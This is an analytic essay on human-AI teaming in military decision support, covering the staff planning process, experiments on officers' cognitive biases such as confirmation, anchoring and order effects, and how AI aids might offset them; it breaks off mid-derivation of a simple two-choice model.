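# Human-AI teaming in military decision support, and whether AI can offset the cognitive biases of staffs

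## How military staffs plan and what AI is asked to do

Human-AI teaming in military decision support is the use of AI systems to help commanders and their staffs understand a situation, work out plans and choose between them. A staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information, prepare options and write plans for a commander. Software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person decides is called a decision-support system. Route planners and logistics calculators are long-standing examples. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, have considerably widened the range of staff work that software can support, because so much of that work is reading and writing documents.

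Armies want AI partly for speed. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that the US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, where mid-career officers learn to plan, is adding AI tools for faster analysis and plan development, so that commanders can decide and act before the enemy does. A more ambitious argument is that AI could also improve judgment. Psychologists have described many cognitive biases, in which judgment departs systematically and predictably from a stated standard such as probability theory. If officers have these biases and a machine does not, the machine might catch the resulting errors before they reach the order.

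### The planning process, step by step

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process, which takes a staff from a new mission to a written order in seven steps. The Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a December 2020 guide for battalion, brigade and division staffs, describes the process in detail. Other NATO armies and Australia use closely related processes.

Suppose a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, receives an order at noon to seize a road bridge and hold it so that a division can cross. The attack starts in 36 hours. The enemy may defend the bridge or blow it up and withdraw.

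The first step is receipt of mission, when the staff is alerted and collects the higher headquarters' order, maps and standing procedures. Each section updates its running estimate, a continuous record of the facts and assumptions in its own field. The commander then divides the time, usually giving subordinate units at least two-thirds of it, so the brigade staff has 12 hours and the battalions have 24. As a rule of thumb, the guide gives roughly four of the 12 hours to receipt and mission analysis, two to developing courses of action, four to testing, comparing and approving them, and two to writing the order. It also suggests holding back a quarter of the 12 hours for surprises, which leaves nine hours. A first warning order goes out to the battalions before any plan exists.

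At this stage of planning, an AI system can search and summarise. The guide recommends a quick meeting within ten minutes of the order's arrival, where each section takes a minute or two to name its main tasks and constraints. A language model that has the order and the relevant manuals can draft those points, but an officer still has to check that it missed nothing.

Mission analysis defines the problem. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) breaks it into 18 sub-steps, including listing the tasks the order states and those it implies, studying enemy and terrain, separating facts from assumptions, and setting the criteria by which the staff will later judge its plans. Much of this work consists of short chains of inference. In one of the guide's examples, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff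 should therefore request 400,000 more gallons and set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance. The Center warns that early errors cause increasing trouble as planning continues. If the staff overlooks the fuel limit, it will base every later option on an overestimate of how far the brigade can travel.

The most important AI function here is fusing reports, or combining many partial observations into one estimate. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at the staff college that had no intelligence officer and used Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, in that role. The students loaded the scenario documents, told the model to cite its sources and ask for missing information, and then fed it 40 scripted reports. After each report, the model updated the weight of evidence for five possible enemy courses of action. It finished with 60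 to 65 per cent on one, 30 to 35 per cent on a second and under 5 per cent on the rest. The students thought the enemy's bridging equipment deserved more weight than the model gave it. This was a classroom exercise with no comparison group, reported by people involved in it. It illustrates the function well but does not measure the accuracy of the estimates.

Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for the mission. Here they might include a frontal attack along the road, a night crossing upstream, or a helicopter landing on the far bank. The number the staff can work out depends on the time available. When time is very short, the guide allows the commander to direct a single course of action, a choice that often rests on intuition and experience. Generating options is therefore an obvious use for AI. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military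 Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system for this step, and credits AI with producing several courses of action and reducing the load on commander and staff. The extra options help only if they differ in substance and the brigade could carry them out.

In course-of-action analysis, usually called wargaming, the staff plays each plan against a thinking enemy in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. An AI system can simulate the enemy or adjudicate, which means ruling on what each clash does to both sides. Thad Weist, Skyler Kepley and Braxton Musgrove tried using a model as adjudicator at the staff college and reported the results in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model ruled that the friendly force would be left at 75 per cent of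 its strength and the enemy at 40, which the staff thought far too optimistic. The model's stated reasons were the artillery, attack aviation and close air support available to the battalion. The planners then realised that they had assumed, without saying so, that this support would do little. They reran the turn, and friendly strength fell to 65 per cent with weak artillery, 70 with weak air support and 55 with both weak.

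The three officers took this as proof that the original ruling was sound. The reruns show that the model's output moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, but they cannot show that 75 per cent was right. The same model had also favoured the friendly side when the officers described every friendly action in detail. The hidden assumption is the more useful result, because wargames are meant to find such assumptions.

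The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cautions that predictions about people, unlike those based on physical laws, lack accurate models and direct data. This caution applies to any simulated enemy, since whether an enemy commander will blow up a bridge is harder to predict than how long a column will take to reach it.

In course-of-action comparison, the staff compares the surviving plans against criteria from mission analysis, such as speed or expected losses. An AI system can look for a criterion that subtly favours one plan, or generate arguments against the leading plan. The commander then decides whether to accept a plan, change it or send the staff back for more work. In orders production, the staff turns the chosen plan into a written order with annexes and timetables. A language model can draft these documents and check them against one another.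 Noll and McConnell describe a prototype that covers the whole sequence, in which one instance of the model acts as chief of staff and assigns work to eight others, each standing in for a staff section such as intelligence or logistics.

Staffs seldom follow these steps neatly. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found in 2015 that units had lost much of their ability to plan in detail and often skipped steps under time pressure. The newer handbook that Kuczynski (2023) introduced in *Military Decision-Making Process* was still meant to reverse bad trends seen in exercises. A fair test of an AI aid would compare it with both the textbook process and the hurried planning staffs actually do.

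### Support system or weapon, tool or teammate

A decision-support system produces a text, a map or a ranking, which has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a 2024 concept note for the UK Government, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle place both on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous decisions. In the middle, people supply context, goals and limits while machines process data and generate recommendations.

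The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is real but less sharp than it looks. A 2012 US policy requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* points out that force may also follow from an AI system's recommendations, so people need to understand and control those systems too. This need explains the interest in meaningful human control, which is roughly the ability to make informed and timely choices that influence what an AI-based system does.

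The committee also gives the usual definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Mutual dependence distinguishes a team from a person with equipment. A soldier relies heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but none of them has its own role to coordinate with the soldier's. To count as a team member, an AI system must be capable of interdependence and some independent action. By that measure, a search box that returns paragraphs of doctrine is a tool, while a model that plays the enemy in a wargame is closer to a teammate because the staff has to respond to its moves.

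The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling AI a teammate or buddy promises more than designers can deliver and may leave users deceived and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves human goals and people stay in control. The National Academies committee granted that the argument had merit and that the AI systems of the time fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the term. It noted that armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals, so a team member need not be human, and that calling something a team does not make its members equal in authority or responsibility. The committee's main reason for keeping the term was that more capable systems need more coordination, and knowledge about coordination comes from research on teams.

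Both sides put a human in charge and disagree mostly about how the word "teaming" affects people's expectations. Shneiderman's concern is more pressing for a staff, because an officer who thinks of software as a colleague may check its work less carefully. The committee judges that a human-AI team will outperform people or machines alone only if the people can predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time.

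### The biases, before and after a machine gives advice

Military institutions have written about cognitive bias for years. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Decision-Making and Problem Solving* (2011), a doctrine note since replaced, lists more than twenty biases and mental shortcuts, and the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service's *Cognitive Biases* (2024) covers 18 for intelligence analysts. Experiments, rather than such lists, can establish whether officers show these biases. Seven of the biases matter most for planning, and the bridge mission can illustrate each.

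Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret information so that it supports what one already believes. An intelligence officer who expects the enemy to blow up a bridge assumes that a truck convoy is carrying explosives and disregards a report of fresh trenches. Anchoring is the influence of an early figure or assessment on later judgment. A new logistics officer who inherits an estimate of six hours for a crossing raises it only to seven, although the current data indicate twelve. The British and Swiss texts both illustrate anchoring with an officer or analyst who takes over a predecessor's work.

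An order effect occurs when the same evidence leads to different conclusions depending on the order in which it arrives. For example, an officer starts at even odds that the enemy will defend a bridge, then receives a report of trenches that doubles those odds and an independent report that halves them. By probability theory, the officer should end at even odds whichever report came first. An officer showing an order effect might expect a defence only if the trenches were reported last.

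Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A planner just back from a tour full of roadside bombs overrates that danger on the road to the bridge and underrates artillery. Overconfidence is certainty that exceeds accuracy, as when a staff officer is 90 per cent sure of arrival times but is right only 60 per cent of the time. It overlaps with optimism bias, the British note's term for overrating a plan's chances, but an officer can also be too sure of a bad outcome.

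Framing occurs when a change in wording changes people's choices. The British note adapts a well-known experiment in which 600 soldiers are at risk. When one course of action saves 200 for certain and the other offers a 33 per cent chance of saving all 600, about 70 per cent of people choose the certain option. When the certain option is described as 400 deaths, nearly 80 per cent prefer to gamble. The note presents the two versions as the same data, but the gamble has only a 30 per cent chance in the second, so more people choose it even though the odds are slightly worse. At the bridge, a commander might approve the night crossing if the slide shows how many soldiers survive but reject it if the slide shows how many die.

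ERDC, a US Army research centre, quotes the psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 account of groupthink, in which the search for agreement in a close-knit group overrides "realistic appraisal" of the alternatives. For example, everyone at the planning table might privately doubt a frontal attack but stay silent because the chief of staff seems to like it. The Forge's *JMAP and Avoiding Groupthink*, an essay on Australian planning, describes the danger as greatest when a team is tired or trying to save time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publication 04* gives the example of the senior officers at Pearl Harbor who agreed that Japan would not dare attack. Groupthink is easy to find after a disaster, but it is harder to pin down than the other six biases because it describes how a group talks and gives no number to compare with a correct answer.

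Another bias, automation bias, arises only once a machine gives advice. It means following the machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, observed a case in a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College. A team asked Donovan, a system built on the language model GPT-4o, for an initial plan, and the plan ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The plan had also anchored the team, so a tool meant to correct one bias can set off another. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal.

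Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice that is at least as good as the alternative. For example, an intelligence officer might see a forecasting model miss once and go back to personal estimates that have a worse record. An observer can't identify either failure from behaviour alone. When Noll and McConnell's students disagreed with the model over the bridging equipment, they may have shown aversion or good judgment, and telling which would require knowing the enemy's true plan.

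### Biases and limits

Forgetting, overload and fatigue also spoil plans, but they are limits on capacity rather than biases. A rough test is whether more sleep, time or people would remove the error. An officer who misses the report about the trenches because 300 others arrived that night is overloaded, but one who reads it and explains it away is biased, and may well do the same when rested.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic of error. Say the crossing really takes six hours. Three exhausted officers estimate four, six and eight, and three rested but optimistic ones all say four. The average of the tired group is exactly right. The average of the optimists is two hours short, and asking ten more of them would not help. For any set of estimates, the mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, the scatter around the average. Extra capacity mostly reduces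 scatter, while correcting a bias means moving the average. (Some limits have a direction too: a staff that forgets tasks will always plan too little time.)

Many of the claims made for AI in staffs concern limits on how much information people can process and how quickly. Walker and Smeddle say that the speed and quantity of data outpace human cognition. The staff college wants faster analysis, and Gallitelli writes about tempo and cognitive load. These are sensible reasons to use a machine, which can read 300 reports without tiring. But they do not show that it makes anyone's judgment less biased, since an officer with a favourite theory can use the same machine to collect support for it faster.

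Cognitive limits and biases reinforce each other. The 2011 British note describes mental short cuts as the brain's way of avoiding overload, so a system that reduces the load might also weaken the biases those short cuts produce. The Swiss handbook goes further and recommends IT systems as a remedy for the sunk cost fallacy (the urge to continue a failing project because of the resources already spent on it), on the grounds that they make decisions more rational. To test this claim about bias, researchers would have to compare judgments made with and without the system against a known standard. Measuring the hours saved would not be enough.

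## Evidence that officers and staffs show cognitive biases

AI can offset a bias only if officers have it. Much of the research on bias tested students on simplified problems. Officers with years of practice at a task might do better than students, or they might be more set in a wrong view. A few experiments, mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s, tested military personnel on tasks similar to those in their own jobs.

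### Intelligence analysts and the first estimate

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy would attack. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), a later attempt to replicate the result, describes the design in detail. Each pair of analysts chose the most likely of three avenues of approach, the routes an attacking force could take, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The pairs then received three batches of 15 reports and gave a new estimate after each batch. In every batch, three reports supported one of the two leading avenues, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the analysts rated all 45 reports from −2 (strongly contradicts their chosen avenue) to +2 (strongly supports it).

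The analysts initially disagreed about the avenue. Whichever one they had chosen, their confidence was generally high and tended to rise as reports came in. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one, often called it neutral and sometimes took it for enemy deception.

Rising confidence alone is weak evidence of bias, because a small rise was justified. Suppose a pair begins at 60 per cent for the northern avenue, 30 for the southern and 10 for the central one, and each supporting report doubles the odds of its own avenue against the other two. By probability theory, the first batch should raise the northern avenue to about 66 per cent, because the central avenue has no support and its probability falls close to zero. Later batches could never take the northern avenue past 67, since north and south gain equally and the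 odds between them stay at two to one. The ratings are better evidence of bias, because analysts on both sides rated the reports for their own avenue as weightier even though support for the two leading avenues was balanced by design.

In a review paper for Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992), Tolcott described an "overwhelming tendency" to treat new information as confirming the first judgment. This is a stronger claim than the 1989 article supports, since the analysts in that study mostly recognized contradictions. The review also reports a follow-up in which analysts chose the items they wanted information about. They were then more likely to attend to disconfirming evidence than when they received reports passively. A real intelligence section gets information both ways. It can send a patrol to look at the southern road, but it receives most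 reports without asking for them.

Cheikes and colleagues ran their version by email with 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years. Participants weighed three explanations for the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and after each round divided 100 points among the explanations. Half of them also used a structured method of analysis meant to reduce bias.

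The researchers then found that people who favoured an explanation tended to rate the next round's evidence as more supportive of it, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.23 among the former analysts and 0.47 among the people without that experience. Squaring these figures suggests that prior belief accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the former analysts' ratings and 22 per cent in the others'. Of 984 ratings of evidence that the researchers had judged to point one way, only 14 pointed the other way. The bias was in how much weight people gave the evidence, as when someone gave a +2 to an item for a favoured explanation and a +1 to a comparable item for a rival.

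These correlations need some caution, partly because the 216 observations behind the overall figure came from only 24 people. The correlations also can't separate bias from knowledge. An engineer who knows how easily powder ignites might favour the friction theory at the start and rate later evidence for it highly without distorting anything. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not score final answers as right or wrong.

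The same study tested for anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression. The researchers ordered the evidence so that friction looked weak at first and, in their judgment, strongest by the end. But among participants without the structured method, average support for the ramming theory rose from 38.3 points to 42.8, while support for friction fell from 30.2 to 28.5. Cheikes and colleagues call this weak support for anchoring. Participants did not always agree with the researchers about which evidence was strong, and their answers varied so widely that the averages are hard to interpret.

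### The order of reports in air defence

Patriot is a ground-based air defence missile system whose officers must judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, sometimes from little information. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested such officers on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which officers received the same information changed how they identified the aircraft and which engagement actions they took, so the effect extended beyond judgments like the analysts' ratings to actions.

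*Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) provides a case with known frequencies, which helps show why that is an error. Its 140 participants were undergraduates playing the commander of a naval ship, so the results are not direct evidence about officers, but the problem closely resembles the one at Fort Bliss. Participants learned, one after the other, whether an aircraft was on a commercial air route and whether it gave a friendly response to a warning. In one version of the training, 18 aircraft were friendly and 18 were hostile. Twelve of the friendly aircraft and six of the hostile ones were on the route, and the same numbers gave a friendly response to the warning.

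Suppose an aircraft is on the route but stays silent, and the commander learns about the route first. The odds start even, and being on the route is twice as common among friendly aircraft, so the chance that this one is friendly rises to 67 per cent. The commander then learns that it is silent. Of the aircraft on the route, four of the 12 friendly ones and four of the six hostile ones stayed silent. Silence is therefore twice as common among the hostile ones, and the chance that this one is friendly drops back to 50 per cent.

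If the commander hears about the silence first, the chance that the aircraft is friendly falls to 33 per cent, then returns to 50 per cent with the news about the route. A direct count gives the same figure, since four of the eight aircraft with this combination in the training set were friendly.

Before training, the students did not behave this way. On average, they put the chance that an aircraft was friendly at 42 per cent when the reassuring report came first and the worrying one last, and at 51 per cent when the order was reversed. The two answers should have matched, whatever odds the students attached to each report. Psychologists call giving too much weight to the last report a recency effect.

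One explanation is a model by the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, which Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues tested in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. In the model, people treat their current belief as an anchor and adjust it after every report, and the higher the belief, the further the same piece of bad news lowers it. In a simple version, good news closes 30 per cent of the distance to certainty, and bad news removes 30 per cent of the current belief. Starting from 50, good news followed by bad takes the belief to 65 and then 45.5, while bad news followed by good takes it to 35 and then 54.5. The nine-point difference happens to be almost exactly what the students showed. Probability theory avoids this gap because it multiplies the odds by two and then by a half, and the two steps cancel.

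The Patriot officers did not always favour the last report. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on the research, Adelman says that which information prevailed depended on whether the officers could explain the latest report away. If they could, they favoured the earlier information, which is a primacy effect; otherwise, they favoured the latest report. For example, an aircraft that has identified itself correctly and then strays from its safe corridor might be dodging a storm. An officer who thinks of the storm keeps the first judgment, while one who can't think of any innocent reason may swing too far towards hostile. Two-person teams also showed order effects, so adding a second person did not reliably remove them.

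The intelligence analysts tended to give early reports more weight, a bias known as primacy. They had 45 reports, many of them neutral, so they could easily interpret new information to fit their old theory. A rule to give the latest report more weight might have helped them, but it would make things worse for a Patriot officer who already overreacts to it.

Some sensitivity to the order of evidence is reasonable. An aircraft that turns off a commercial route after a warning has behaved differently from one that was off the route all along. Order effects count as bias only when the order carries no information, as when two independent reports reach headquarters in whichever order the radio operators passed them on.

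### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's system held data that fitted a civil airliner, although a Hanover College teaching exercise attributes the mistake to the ship's radar. Arcadia Cognerati's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston* recounts that the aircraft was climbing while the crew believed it was a descending fighter.

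A National Academies volume on human cognitive abilities cites what looks like the same case as an example of confirmation bias, in which the crew gave too much weight to evidence of a military aircraft and too little to evidence of a civilian one. That explanation may well be right, but the case can't establish it. According to Tolcott's review in Collyer, the captain and the team in the combat information centre were busy fighting small surface vessels when the aircraft appeared, and decisions in those waters had to be made in minutes or even seconds. A calm crew with half an hour to spare might have read the altitude correctly. If so, overload caused much of the error, whatever the crew expected to see.

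The error on the Vincennes also differed from the bias that the experiments measured. The analysts and the participants in the Iowa study mostly gave unwelcome evidence too little weight. The crew mistook a climb for a descent, which reverses the evidence, and only 14 of those 984 ratings contained a reversal. People reading documents at their desks are a poor guide to a crew in a gunfight, where stress might cause reversals that the experiments would not. The Vincennes case and the experiments do not simply confirm each other, although writers on bias often discuss them together.

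Hindsight also makes the decision to fire look worse than it did on the information the crew had. In an earlier incident in the Gulf, USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an attack and suffered serious casualties. A captain has to weigh the risk of shooting down an airliner against the risk of failing to stop a real attacker. If both errors would cost the same number of lives, the captain should fire once an attack seems more likely than not. If the missed attack would cost half as many lives, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Either way, a captain who wrongly believes that a fighter is diving at the ship may be choosing correctly given that belief. The error is in the belief, and changing the threshold would make one kind of disaster less likely but the other more likely.

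Famous cases also come to notice because they ended badly. The dedication of the Australian Air Power Development Centre's *Shoot Don't Shoot* (2021) names the dead of Flight 655 together with 26 people aboard a flight called Eagle and 42 inside a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma centre at Kunduz. Readers can learn a good deal from such cases about how fatal mistakes unfold, but not how often jumping to a conclusion does harm, because the collection leaves out crews who did so on equally thin evidence and happened to be right. The Vincennes case supports a more limited finding that is still useful to designers of decision support, which is that a ship's computer can hold the right data while the people around it act on a wrong belief.

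### Whether the laboratory standard fits command

Some researchers question the standard used to identify biases. The psychologist Gary Klein and others study naturalistic decision making by watching experienced people at work instead of giving them problems with known answers. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects much of this research. In one chapter, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is an inappropriate standard for judging or aiding most human decisions. If they are right, a decision that departs from that theory is not necessarily a mistake.

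Klein's group observed firefighters, and also Army personnel in battlefield planning exercises. They found that experienced people normally notice how a situation resembles ones they have dealt with before, recall what worked then, and imagine how it would work now, rather than weighing several options against each other. If the action seems likely to work, they go ahead, and if not, they adapt it and try again. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. It fits poorly with a planning process in which the staff develops several courses of action and compares them against criteria. On Klein's account, a commander who goes straight to one plan may be using experience well, even though a researcher with a checklist would record a failure to consider alternatives.

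Panels that investigate intelligence failures often cite biases from the psychology literature. *Overcoming Decision Making Bias*, an article from the research institute RTI, similarly warns that these panels may be generalising too far from the experiments in that literature.

This criticism applies to some of the military experiments more than others. It partly applies to the study of Army analysts, because enemies do feint, and an analyst with good grounds for expecting an attack in the north is right to wonder whether activity in the south is a decoy. But the analysts all started from the same scenario and disagreed about what it meant, so they can't all have had strong grounds for their first choice. Their confidence still tended to rise whichever avenue they had picked. The criticism applies even less to the Patriot result. Those were trained officers on their own service's simulators,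 and experience doesn't justify judging the same facts about an aircraft differently when they arrive in a different order, unless the order itself is informative.

The main reply to Klein is that recognition works only for people who have learned which patterns to trust, and that learning takes regular feedback. Weather forecasters get this feedback because they make a prediction every day and find out the next day whether it came true. Tolcott's review cites a 1977 study of forecasters who had been stating the chance of rain as a percentage. When they said 70 per cent, it rained very close to 70 per cent of the time.

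The students on the simulated ship improved in the same way. Wang and colleagues told them the true identity of the aircraft after training trials, and the recency effect had disappeared by the time they had done 108 of these. Other errors lasted longer. After all 144 trials, the students had learned whether most aircraft were friendly, but they still underestimated the size of the majority. Their average starting estimate that an aircraft was friendly was 69 per cent in a group where three quarters were friendly, and 40 per cent in a group where a quarter were.

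In war, an intelligence officer seldom gets anything like 144 quick and clear answers. Suppose the officer predicts an attack on the bridge, the brigade reinforces it and no attack comes. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the reinforcements deterred the enemy. The officer may also move to another post before anyone finds out. Firefighters, by contrast, soon find out when they have misread a fire. Klein's account is therefore most convincing for the parts of command that units rehearse repeatedly with visible results, such as moving a column or reacting to an ambush, and least convincing for estimates of an enemy commander's intentions, which is where the analysts went wrong.

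Experience seems to make some difference. In the Iowa study, the former analysts showed about half the correlation of the others, but the researchers had not recruited them for a comparison, and each group had only twelve people. Experience also does not affect everyone in the same way. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues worked with US Army officers and describe two opposite faults in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*: some officers abandoned a hypothesis too readily, and others kept one too long. Such a group might look unbiased on average while most of its members were making mistakes. A tool that urged all of them to consider alternatives would help those who kept a hypothesis too long but unsettle those who already changed their minds too easily.

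### How much bias there is to offset, and in which tasks

The few measurements of experienced people show modest biases. The clearest estimate is the 0.23 from the Iowa study, but it combines participants who used the structured method with others who did not. The figure was 0.18 for the seven former analysts who worked without the method and 0.77 for the five people who had neither the method nor the experience. These groups are tiny, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a bias measured in novices is the same size in a staff full of majors. That caution also applies to the nine-point order effect, which was measured in untrained students.

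None of these experiments measures how much harm the bias does. The Army study measured confidence and ratings, and the Iowa study used a problem with no known correct answer, so responses could not be scored as right or wrong. The Fort Bliss experiment came closest, because the order of information changed engagement decisions, though only under certain conditions. These results can't be used to estimate how many plans fail because of confirmation bias, or how many lives a perfect corrective would save.

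The tasks studied are also narrow. The Army study bears directly on one part of mission analysis, the estimate of where the enemy will attack. The Iowa task resembles the slower work of an analyst sorting through conflicting testimony. Identifying aircraft is a watch crew's job and has little in common with writing a brigade's order beyond the need to combine reports as they arrive. None of the experiments tested course-of-action comparison, wargaming or logistics scheduling. They also did not test groupthink in a whole staff, since the analysts worked in pairs and the Patriot research used teams of no more than two. A designer who wants an AI system to stop an intelligence section from discounting awkward reports would be addressing a documented bias. The designer would first have to measure other suspected biases, such as optimistic estimates of crossing times or reluctance to challenge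 a plan the chief of staff favours.

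## How an AI aid could offset a bias, and when the team gains

Simple record-keeping software could offer some help to an intelligence section that discounts reports contradicting its theory. The software can keep every report and apply the same rule to each, regardless of when it arrived or which theory it supports. Other aids change which facts or options officers see, or when they see the machine's answer. Each method targets a different bias and can fail in a different way. Even good advice improves a staff's decisions only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

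### Ways to offset a bias

Software can remove an order effect by multiplying the odds for the officer, who only has to enter a ratio for each report. The ratio is how many times likelier the report would be if the enemy planned to defend the bridge than if they planned to blow it up. Starting from even odds, ratios of 2, 3 and 0.5 in any order give odds of three to one, or a 75 per cent chance that the enemy plans to defend the bridge.

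This method fails if the ratios are wrong. The Army analysts in the 1989 experiment gave too little weight to unwelcome reports, and an officer with the same habit might enter a ratio of 2 when 3 was fair. The software would then return 67 per cent, whatever order the reports came in. It would also count the same trench twice if two patrols reported it and nobody noticed the duplication. The multiplication is still better left to ordinary software, because a language model that reads the whole file at once may not remove the order effect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, cites a study in which the models' accuracy changed when identical clinical information came in a different order.

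An AI aid can counter availability bias by showing base rates, or how often something happens in comparable cases. Suppose one stretch of road in ten has mines, and a drone flags 80 per cent of the mined stretches and 20 per cent of the clear ones. Out of 100 stretches, it correctly flags eight and wrongly flags 18, so only about 31 per cent of the flagged stretches have mines. A planner who has just returned from a tour with many roadside bombs may treat every flag as near certain, and seeing the base rate would correct that.

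Truly comparable cases are hard to find. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that a system trained on one adversary's tactics would do poorly against another. A base rate from the last war could therefore mislead a planner as much as the vivid memory it replaces.

Base rates also affect how officers should combine their own judgment with a machine's, as Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) point out in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose a scout checks the same road, is exactly as accurate as the drone and errs independently of it. If the staff assumes mines only where both report them, it judges about 93 per cent of the stretches correctly. If it assumes mines where either reports them, it judges about 67 per cent correctly. On a road with mines on nine stretches in ten, the two figures swap. The more accurate rule is not always the safer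 one, however, since on the first road it misses 36 per cent of the mines.

An AI system can also generate options before the staff settles on one, so that the first plan does not become an anchor. The National Academies committee describes a 2021 study of helicopter route planning. Pilots tended to follow the system's path when it offered only one, even if another would have saved time and fuel, but they were more likely to pick the best path when the display showed several.

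A longer list helps only people who can recognise the right answer on it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed paid online raters up to three candidate answers from a language model, in random order and without the model's confidence. When the model's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time in a test about deceptive AI behaviour and 16 per cent in one about values, which is worse than picking at random. People probably chose the wrong answer for some of the same reasons that the model ranked it first.

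An AI aid could counter confirmation bias and groupthink by arguing against the favoured plan. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates by online chat, and randomly assigned the groups to work with or without help from a language model. Each member had facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool its information to find the best one. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and made a case for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. It had no access to the right answer. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) did so when it addressed the whole group, and the same number did when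 it messaged members privately.

This result is encouraging for staffs, because an intelligence officer and a logistics officer often have different information about the same problem. But the experiment tested the three kinds of help together, so it can't show how much the counter-arguments contributed. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgment.

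Rank could also change the effect. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of a language model as devil's advocate, one junior participant felt less alone in disagreeing, while another thought the extra effort was pointless if the decision came out the same. An aid that objects to every plan, including good ones, would harm officers like those whom Cohen and colleagues saw abandoning a hypothesis too readily.

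Asking staff for their own estimate before showing them the machine's helps guard against automation bias. The National Academies committee found that people often start from an AI recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, so they are not an independent check on the system. Timing seems to matter. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people's estimates moved about 51 per cent of the way from an anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the background information they needed, and 68 per cent when they saw it afterwards.

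Advice can still sway people who have already committed to an estimate. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged tissue samples alone, saw an AI estimate and then judged again. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and it influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be the right response. If an officer estimates six hours for a crossing, the software estimates 12, and the two are equally accurate and err independently, the best estimate is nine. Moving just as far towards software with a poor record would be a bias.

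The procedure also takes time. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, simulated a version in which people work through every case alone and consult the AI only when they are unsure. Decisions improved, but the simulation did not account for the extra work. The method also depends on people recognizing when they might be wrong, so an overconfident officer would rarely consult the AI.

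### A two-choice model

Asking for the staff's answer first also lets researchers count how often advice helps and how often it harms. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a person makes a first judgment, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final judgment. A simple model of this sequence shows when the team gains.

Suppose the staff has to judge whether the enemy will defend the bridge or blow it up, and one answer is right. The staff's first answer is right with probability h. The AI is right with probability a_R when the staff is right, and with probability a_W when the staff is wrong. If the two agree, the staff keeps its answer. If they disagree, the staff drops a right answer for wrong advice at rate w, and a wrong answer for right advice at rate r.

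The team can end up right in two ways. The staff may start right and stay right, which happens unless the AI is wrong and the staff follows it. Or it may start wrong, get the right advice and take it. Adding the two gives:

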